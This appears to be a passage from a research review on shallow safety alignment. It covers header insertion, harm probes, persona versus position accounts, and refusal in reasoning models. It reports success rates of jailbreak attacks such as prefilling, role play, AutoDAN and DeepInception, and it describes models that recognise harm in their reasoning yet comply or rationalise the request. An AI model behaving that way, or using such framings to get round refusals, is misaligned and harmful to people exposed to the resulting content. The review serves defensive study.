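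With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 prefilled tokens of a harmful answer. Without it, the model refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after 500 tokens rose from at most 1.3% to between 79.2% and 93.6%, depending on the set of requests.

Whether the header triggers a refusal depends on the text before it. On seven benchmarks of ordinary questions, inserting it made Gemma refuse at most 0.6% of the time. Asking Gemma whether its previous response was harmful worked slightly better on the harmful answers, at 95.0% to 99.2%, but that question hints at a problem and the header doesn't.

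### Reading harm from the header

To see what the header does inside a model, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of the model's activations. They stopped harmful and harmless responses every 25 tokens, up to 500, and read the activations at the last token of the response so far and at a token in a newly inserted header. This gave 600,000 training examples.

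Probes on the header classified more than 99.5% of new examples correctly in models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Probes on the last ordinary token did worse at every layer.

The harmful responses all came from one jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless ones came from public collections, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. But they also worked on harmful text that the tested models wrote themselves. Stopping every response the probe flagged cut the success rate of four automated attacks on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. One of the four was AutoDAN, whose prompts are derived from role play, so the header can reveal harm even when such a prompt has got past the model's refusals.

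Zhang and colleagues also inserted other tokens into responses from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well a probe could detect harm at each one. The word "assistant" alone often gave the most accurate probe. Other special tokens from the header, such as the one that ends a turn, also worked well, but a newline was much less effective. The comparison did not measure how often each token brought back refusals.

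A model's activations can evidently distinguish harmful text from harmless text even when its behaviour doesn't. In a DeepSeek model, the probe caught nearly all the harmful responses, although inserting the header restored refusals less reliably than in other models. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the probe still caught more than 99% of Gemma's responses to 100-token prefills.

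### Why another study found the signal gone

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and trained a linear probe on the final layer's activations at the end of each request, where it distinguished the two kinds with more than 98% accuracy. After a compliant opening, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and it stayed only slightly above that as the response continued. They conclude that the style of the opening overwrites the model's representation of what the user wants.

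The researchers trained this probe to recognise harm at one position and then applied it at others. Its failure there shows that the information no longer takes the same form in the final layer, but the model may still have it. Activations in the final layer mainly determine the next token, and after the same agreeable opening, that token may be similar whether the request is about a weapon or a kettle.

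Another, more basic reason to doubt that anything is overwritten is that a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. The activations at the request therefore stay the same however long the response becomes, and later tokens can still draw on them. Zhou's result suggests that the tokens of a compliant opening don't carry this information forward to the final layer in the same form, while Zhang's suggests that header tokens gather it, along with evidence from the harmful text written since.

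That could also explain why the two groups disagree about when harm is easiest to detect. Zhou's group found that harmful and harmless cases were easiest to tell apart at the end of the request. Zhang's group found them hard to tell apart there, but easier at headers inserted further into the response. Zhou's group used plain requests, while Zhang's drew some of its data from a collection of jailbreak prompts, so the responses in Zhang's data may have shown harm more clearly than the requests did.

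The information can also be read from the response tokens. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, trained probes on the header tokens of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied them to the first 50 tokens of its responses. Probes from the middle layers still distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones with high accuracy.

They also found that models rely on the header when deciding whether to refuse. In one test, they replaced part of what a model had computed for a harmful request with what it had computed for a harmless one. Most of the six models they tested were much more inclined to comply when the replacement was made at the header than when it was made at the request itself. The most likely explanation for all these results is that information about harm remains available throughout a response, but the model mostly acts on it at the header.

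### Training a model to act on the signal later

Zhou and colleagues developed a two-stage training method to make models react to harm at any point. They first train a small network, g, to recognise a request's intent from the model's activations. It learns to give nearly the same output for a harmful request whether the request appears alone or is followed by a compliant opening, an adversarial suffix, or part of a harmful answer. It also learns to give different outputs for different requests.

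In the second stage, the model starts from one of these altered versions and writes several continuations. Reinforcement learning then favours the ones that score above the group's average. Part of the score is a penalty at each token,

$$p_t = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g(s_t), z) - \tau\big)$$

where s<sub>t</sub> stands for the activations at token t, z is the network's output for the original harmful request, and τ is a threshold. The penalties add up over the response. With τ at 0.2 and a similarity of 0.7, each token costs 0.5, so a harmful continuation of 100 tokens loses 50 points. One that turns into a refusal after 10 tokens loses only 5. A separate reward for general quality discourages empty or garbled responses.

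The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 27.1% → 0% | 51.2% → 0% | 25.6% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 51.0% → 15.6% | 72.9% → 0% | 27.0% → 0% |
| PAIR | 24.2% → 12.5% | 28.6% → 17.3% | 36.7% → 16.5% |
| DeepInception | 8.4% → 6.5% | 86.6% → 24.5% | 88.7% → 0% |

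DeepInception places a request inside several layers of imagined scenes, so it is closer to fictional framing than the other attacks. If the shallow account is right, we would expect the large drops for Llama-3.1 and Qwen, since the training didn't use stories. But the "before" figures for every attack except prefilling come from papers by other groups, who may have run or scored the attacks differently. The success rates also don't show whether the trained models stopped partway through a scene or refused to begin one.

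The trained models' scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, coding and truthfulness changed by less than four points. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, so we can't rule out that the models had become more likely to refuse strange prompts in general.

It is also unclear whether the method preserves the signal, as Zhou and colleagues intend. The penalty falls on activations that resemble the harmful request, so a model could improve its score by letting the signal fade while still answering. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell to 0%, which suggests that the models mostly learned to stop giving harmful answers, but this is evidence about their behaviour, not about what they still represent.

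### Two readings of the same tokens

On the shallow account, inserting the header works because it returns the model to the start of a turn, where a refusal is likely. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that training on refusals at the start of responses concentrated the models' safety in the header tokens. On the persona account, the header works because it identifies the next speaker as the Assistant, the character that refuses.

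Ordinary training data can't separate these explanations. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) says that developers usually train a model to produce the text labelled as the assistant's, while text labelled as the user's comes from elsewhere and may contain anything. The model therefore learns to refuse only as the Assistant and nearly always at the start of a turn.

Tests of single tokens don't separate the start of a turn from the name of a speaker either. The token that ends a turn doesn't name a speaker, and the word "assistant" doesn't start a turn by itself, yet both made harm easy to detect. The two always appear together in training, so each could have become a cue for the other.

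In Llama-2 and in the Mistral model that Zhang's group tested, the header contains no name. It is just a marker that closes the user's message. Probes still worked well on it, so a written name is unnecessary. But only the Assistant speaks after that marker, which therefore identifies the speaker as reliably as a name would.

One result does favour the shallow account. After 500 harmful tokens in the Assistant's own turn, naming the Assistant again made Claude Sonnet 4 go back to refusing almost every time. The shallow account can explain this, because under it a new turn makes a refusal likely whatever the previous turn contained. The persona account treats a harmful opening as evidence of a careless speaker, so 500 harmful tokens should be overwhelming evidence that this Assistant is careless, and naming the same Assistant again shouldn't cancel it.

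On the persona account, the header could be strong evidence for the careful Assistant that training produced, but only if the most recent cue counts for much more than earlier ones. The original header was also present during prefilling, and a few dozen harmful tokens outweighed it. Language models may weight recent cues this heavily, but that is an additional assumption.

### Separating position from speaker

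A proper test would vary the speaker's label and its position independently. The table gives the simplest predictions for a harmful request.

| Label and position | Shallow account | Persona account |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's label at the start of a turn | Usually refuses | Usually refuses |
| Another speaker's label at the start of a turn | Usually refuses | Refuses less often |
| Assistant's label partway through a turn | Continues | Usually refuses |
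| Another speaker's label partway through a turn | Continues | Continues, unless the new speaker would object |

A play script would be a natural way to put a label partway through a turn. Suppose the model that refuses questions about kettles is writing a scene in which a woman has begun to tell her neighbour how she descales her kettle. The next line belongs to a character called the Assistant in one version and to a postman in the other. The woman's words are the same in both, no turn ends, and both characters are new to the scene. If the Assistant cut the explanation short much more often than the postman did, the persona account would explain the difference better. Researchers should also run both scripts on the base model, since any writer might expect an assistant to be more careful than a postman.

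The effect of changing the label at the start of a turn is harder to interpret, because an aligned model has probably never been trained on a header that names a postman. If the model refused less often, the unfamiliar header might be the reason. Researchers could test many unfamiliar labels, including scrupulous characters, unscrupulous ones and meaningless strings. If unfamiliarity is the cause, refusals should fall about equally for all of them, whereas the persona account predicts that refusals will depend on the character.

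A better solution would be to make the other label familiar by training a base model on conversations in which the Assistant and a postman both answer harmless questions, but only the Assistant receives harmful requests and refuses them. Developers would then give the postman harmful requests. If he complied as readily as he would in the base model, the training would have tied refusal to the Assistant. If he refused as often as the Assistant did, the training would have tied refusal to the start of a turn or to harmful requests in general. Prefilling the postman's turn with a few harmful tokens would help to distinguish these two possibilities, since refusals tied to the start of a turn should disappear.

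### Existing tests that come close

Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but several studies have made some of the same changes. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatBug* that Llama-3 still refused nearly all harmful requests when its template was replaced with another that also names an assistant, but refused far fewer when the prompt had no role or turn markers. Refusals therefore don't depend on the exact tokens of the header. Removing all the markers removes both the speaker's name and the turn boundary, so this result doesn't show which one matters.

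Leong and colleagues restored refusals without adding a header. Whenever their probe detected harm during a response, they strengthened the harm signal in the model's activations. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the success rate of AIM, a well-known prompt that casts the model as an amoral adviser, from 89.3% to 0%. Since the model refused without a new turn or the Assistant's name, the header may matter mainly because the model gathers evidence of harm there, which is compatible with both accounts. However, an artificially strengthened signal may have effects that a natural one wouldn't.

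Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured who a model represents as speaking. They placed identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained probes to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the text was the same under each label, the probes couldn't rely on its style. When the researchers labelled real user messages as the output of a software tool, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text.

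Style can thus outweigh a label. In the postman experiment, the model may therefore represent the Assistant as speaking if a turn labelled as the postman's begins in the Assistant's usual style. The label should have the most influence on the first token, before the new turn has any style.

Ye and colleagues also compared the effects of position and labels for system messages. The later a token came, the less the model represented it as system text, and inserting system labels made no difference. The assistant header clearly works differently, since it had a large effect even after 500 tokens. But it also started a new turn, so we can't attribute the effect to the label alone.

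*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) is the closest test of starting a turn with another speaker's label. Nguyen found that the Assistant's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones also affected what models predicted the user would say. This effect was small or close to zero in base models, appeared after post-training in several model families, and was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning on data without user turns could also change it.

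This result, like Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test, counts against the strong persona account, although a preference between tasks isn't a refusal. It also doesn't easily fit the strict shallow account, because developers don't train refusals in the user's turn. If refusals spread to other speakers in the same way, replacing the Assistant's label with the postman's would make refusals less common, but still more common than in the base model.

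## Models that reason before they answer

Most of the leading models of 2026 write out some reasoning before the answer that the user sees. They therefore have two openings, one at the start of the reasoning and one at the start of the answer, often hundreds of tokens apart. If z is the reasoning and y the answer, the probability that the model writes both is

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

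A request for a story could act on either factor, by changing the model's reasoning or by changing what the model writes after the same reasoning.

### Where the critical opening might be

The first sentence or two of the reasoning may now determine whether the model refuses. The start of the answer may still determine this, in which case a model can reason carefully and still comply once its answer begins as a scene. Or neither opening may matter, because the model reaches a decision by reasoning about the request and keeps to it however the answer begins.

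| What decides the outcome | Shallow account's prediction for fiction | Persona account's prediction for fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | Fiction works when the reasoning begins by planning the scene | Fiction works when the reasoning begins in a voice other than the Assistant's |
| Start of the answer | Fiction works even after reasoning that recognises the harm | Fiction works when a character speaks in the answer, whoever did the reasoning |
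| The conclusion of the reasoning | Fiction fails whenever the reasoning concludes that the model should refuse | Fiction works only if the character changes that conclusion |

If the conclusion of a model's reasoning determines whether it complies, the shallow alignment account no longer describes that model, though it may still describe how the model behaves with reasoning turned off.

### Role-play prompts with reasoning turned on

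Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their role-play tests on Qwen3-14B with reasoning turned on. They used the same 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests in both modes and averaged the results over their four wrappers.

| Harmful compliance | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain requests | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| AdvBench, role-play prompts | 97.4% | 91.1% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 25.0% | 29.5% |
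| HarmBench, role-play prompts | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Being able to reason did not stop role-play prompts from working, at least on this model. The small drop on AdvBench may not be due to reasoning. The model had 1,536 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined, so some answers may have been cut short. The researchers don't present the comparison as a fair test of reasoning.

In this mode, the assistant header comes before the reasoning. The signal of harm was again much weaker at the header than at the request, so the prompt had already affected the model before it began to reason. That would matter most if the start of the reasoning determines whether the model complies. But we can't tell from the compliance rates whether the model failed to identify the harm while reasoning or identified it and complied anyway.

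Simple role-play prompts work far less well on the strongest models. In tests of frontier models, the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that fixed templates, including role play, ciphers and other disguises, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model. Automated attacks that kept refining their prompts still worked. Reasoning and training on well-known templates may both have contributed to the low figure, but the tests didn't separate their effects.

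Models can still respond badly in longer role play. Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* (2026) describes a test of twelve frontier models on a harmful role play in which the user begins to show real distress. Only one of five providers had flagship models that handled it consistently. The test used a single scenario, run ten times per model, and measured whether models notice a person in trouble more than whether they reveal dangerous information.

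Developers' reports often group results in ways that hide the effect of fiction. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. To test either account, we would need separate rates for the same requests asked plainly and as fiction, with the reasoning included.

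### The first sentences of the reasoning

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) provide the best evidence that the critical opening has moved. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, the model wrote five pieces of reasoning, then five answers after each one. Answers to a request were much more consistent when they followed the same piece of reasoning, which shows that whether a model would refuse was not always settled before it began to reason.

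The researchers then chose 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The first sentence often settled the outcome in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to recall and discuss safety policies in its reasoning, a method called deliberative alignment. No such training is documented for the Llama model, but the models also differ in size and design, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

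For one request about fraud, the researchers prefilled the Llama model's reasoning with different first sentences and scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Answers averaged 0.00 and 0.07 after two sentences that described somebody asking the question, and 0.87 and 0.98 after two that presented it as something the writer was trying to work out. A Qwen model trained to imitate the same teacher showed the same pattern.

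None of these sentences was a refusal or an agreement, so avoiding a refusal can't explain the difference. A defender of the shallow account can say that each sentence started one of several possible responses, which the model then continued. On the more specific persona account, someone who receives a request is probably the Assistant, while someone puzzling over a question could be anybody. But a fifth sentence is evidence against an explanation based on the speaker alone. It also presented the question as the writer's own, framed as how to teach somebody else, and it led to scores of only 0.18 in Llama and 0.58 in Qwen.

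Developers can also make the start of the reasoning safer. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained the same Llama model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first", and trained only those eight tokens. The success rate of DAN prompts, which cast the model as a character without restrictions, fell from 82.7% to 5.7%. Training the model to refuse directly lowered it only to 66.7%. For PAIR, the automated rewriting attack, the new opening cut the success rate from 95.0% to 26.3%.

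This result strongly supports the shallow account, since changing eight tokens made most prompts that assign a persona fail. However, the trained sentence also sounds like the Assistant, so it may have worked by returning the model to the Assistant persona. The model also repeated the sentence after the opening, writing it more than eight times per response under PAIR, compared with 1.7 times for plain harmful requests. Some of the protection may have come from these later reminders.

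Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, introduced SafeThink, a method that requires no training. It scores each step of a model's reasoning for safety and adds the reminder "Wait, think safely" when the score is too low. They tested it on six models that read both images and text. In R1-Onevision, one of the six, the attack success rate on a set of image-based jailbreaks fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. Allowing the reminder only in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

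A reminder to think again, with no mention of safety, didn't bring the reasoning up to the required score, so the content of the early text evidently matters, as well as the interruption. But the researchers compared different numbers of early steps and didn't compare early steps with late ones, so their results show that an early reminder is sufficient, not that a later one would fail.

The critical sentence may also come after the first one. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025; a different group from Zhou, Song and colleagues) found that models typically begin by restating the request, and that the next sentence indicates whether the response will be safe. In the 30 responses they checked from each of two models, every response began with a restatement, and such a sentence followed in 86.7% of one model's responses and all of the other's. This suggests that the critical point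 is where the model moves from describing the request to dealing with it. For a story, that could be the sentence where it starts to plan the scene.

### The last tokens before the answer

Other evidence suggests that the start of the answer still matters. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, then applied the probe throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, but fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no fall.

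This looks like the drop that Chowdhury's group found at the assistant header, except that it occurs at the boundary between reasoning and answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often. They also traced the drop to a small share of the attention heads. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, although this could have changed the reasoning as well as the start of the answer.

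The high scores before the drop may reflect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. The probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it could have learned to detect the subject instead of the refusal. A model discussing a dangerous request would then score highly even if it was never going to refuse.

Models can also recover at the boundary between reasoning and answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) rated each model's reasoning and answers on about 41,000 prompts and found that the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answer in every model. It also describes cases in which a model works through harmful details and then refuses. If the critical opening is the start of the reasoning, the strict shallow account implies that the harmful text should continue into the answer. If the critical opening is the start of the answer, the model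 gets a fresh chance to refuse there. Placing the opening at the start of the answer also fits the finding that gpt-oss mostly resisted prefilled text in its reasoning but not in its answer.

The two sets of findings needn't conflict. The first sentence might determine whether one model refuses, while in another model the outcome isn't settled until the answer begins. Either way, the first few tokens a model writes aren't always where a refusal is most likely to be lost.

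### Training models to reason about risk

If reasoning its way to a decision protects a model, training it on good safety reasoning should protect it against disguised requests as well as plain ones. Before developing *SafeKey*, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning about safety and 915 harmless requests. The table gives the share of an 8-billion-parameter model's responses that received the highest harmfulness score. *SafeKey* adds training that strengthens the signal of harm before the telling sentence and makes the model rely more on its own restatement of the request.

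| Test | Original | Trained on safety reasoning | With SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 26.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.8% | 27.6% | 18.0% |
| Attacks over several turns | 42.7% | 48.3% | 39.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 70.2% | 24.0% | 12.4% |

Training on safety reasoning almost eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but disguised requests still drew harmful answers more than a quarter of the time. The models also answered fewer harmless requests that contained alarming words. They answered 96.8% of these before training, 82.6% after it and 78.2% with *SafeKey*.

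For 148 successful attacks on the model trained on safety reasoning, the researchers gave the same model only its own restatement of each request and asked whether the request was safe. It labelled 80.4% of them unsafe. That suggests the model had the information it needed and didn't use it. However, all 148 requests were harmful, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would label a harmless request unsafe.

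Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, use "reasoning" in another sense, since their system doesn't write any. A classifier uses the model's activations to sort each prompt as harmful, harmless or uncertain. Harmful prompts get a fixed refusal, and apparently harmless ones go to a copy of the model trained on recovery examples by Qi's method. For uncertain prompts, the system compares the predictions of the original model and the copy at every token. If they differ sharply, the copy chooses the next token. Otherwise, the system blends the two predictions.

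| Attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No defence | Recovery-trained copy alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 81.5% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepInception | 23.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% |

These results can't show what written reasoning does, but the middle column reports what is probably the closest test so far of recovery training against fiction, since DeepInception uses nested fictional scenes. The training cut prefilling's success rate by 99% and DeepInception's by 71%. Fiction therefore lost much of its effect, as the shallow account predicts, though less than prefilling did. As in Qi's study, the ordinary refusals in the training data might explain some of the improvement.

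### Complying after recognising the harm

The hardest cases for both accounts to explain are those in which the model identifies the danger and then complies. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, which found that models in role play sometimes gave harmful answers even though their reasoning had identified the safety risk.

An invented example shows how much of fiction's effect could come from such cases.

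| | Plain request | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recognises the harm | 95% | 70% |
| Harmful answers when it does | 1% | 50% |
| Harmful answers when it doesn't | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful answers overall | 4% | 62% |

If fiction had only made the harm harder to recognise, the overall rate would have risen to about 19% (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.60). That difficulty doesn't explain the other 43 percentage points, so training a model to notice danger more reliably would do little to reduce them.

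The shallow account is harder to defend here because the model reasons at length before it answers. Suppose the kettle model reasons that it shouldn't explain descaling, then begins its answer with rain on a kitchen window and goes on to give the method. The story's opening can't have stopped the model from considering a refusal, because the model had already considered one. A defender could say that the reasoning began by planning the scene and that the warning came too late to change the plan. If so, warnings in the first sentence of the reasoning should prevent compliance more often than equally clear warnings later on. Alternatively, the start of the answer may outweigh the reasoning, but a defender would then have to explain why the reasoning didn't make the answer likely to start with a refusal.

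Reasoning poses a problem for the persona account because the model may reason in the Assistant's voice. When it writes about what the user wants and whether that is safe, it sounds like the Assistant considering a part, not like a smuggler speaking. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) found that reasoning may make models worse at role play, which would make sense if they often fall out of character when they reason. Yet Qwen3 still complied with about 90% of role-play prompts when it reasoned.

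If the Assistant recognises the harm and decides to write the scene anyway, no other character has made that decision. This fits the idea that fiction makes the Assistant more compliant, but not the idea that fiction replaces it. The strong form could still hold if the Assistant decides to refuse, but the smuggler starts speaking and ignores that decision.

The model's reasoning may also lead it to comply. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to reason about harmless subjects such as mathematics can rationalise harmful requests in their reasoning. A model could note that a request is dangerous, decide that the user is only writing a novel, and comply. That bad conclusion would explain the compliance without either account. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour, so a warning in it could be a stock phrase with little influence on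 the answer.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by swapping parts of two responses to the same story request, one where the model refused and one where it complied. They would pair the reasoning from each response with the first sentence of the other's answer, then let the model continue. If the answer's first sentence mostly determined whether the model wrote harmful content, the critical opening would still be at the start of the answer. If the reasoning mostly determined it, they could swap only the first sentence of the reasoning to see whether that was enough to change the outcome.
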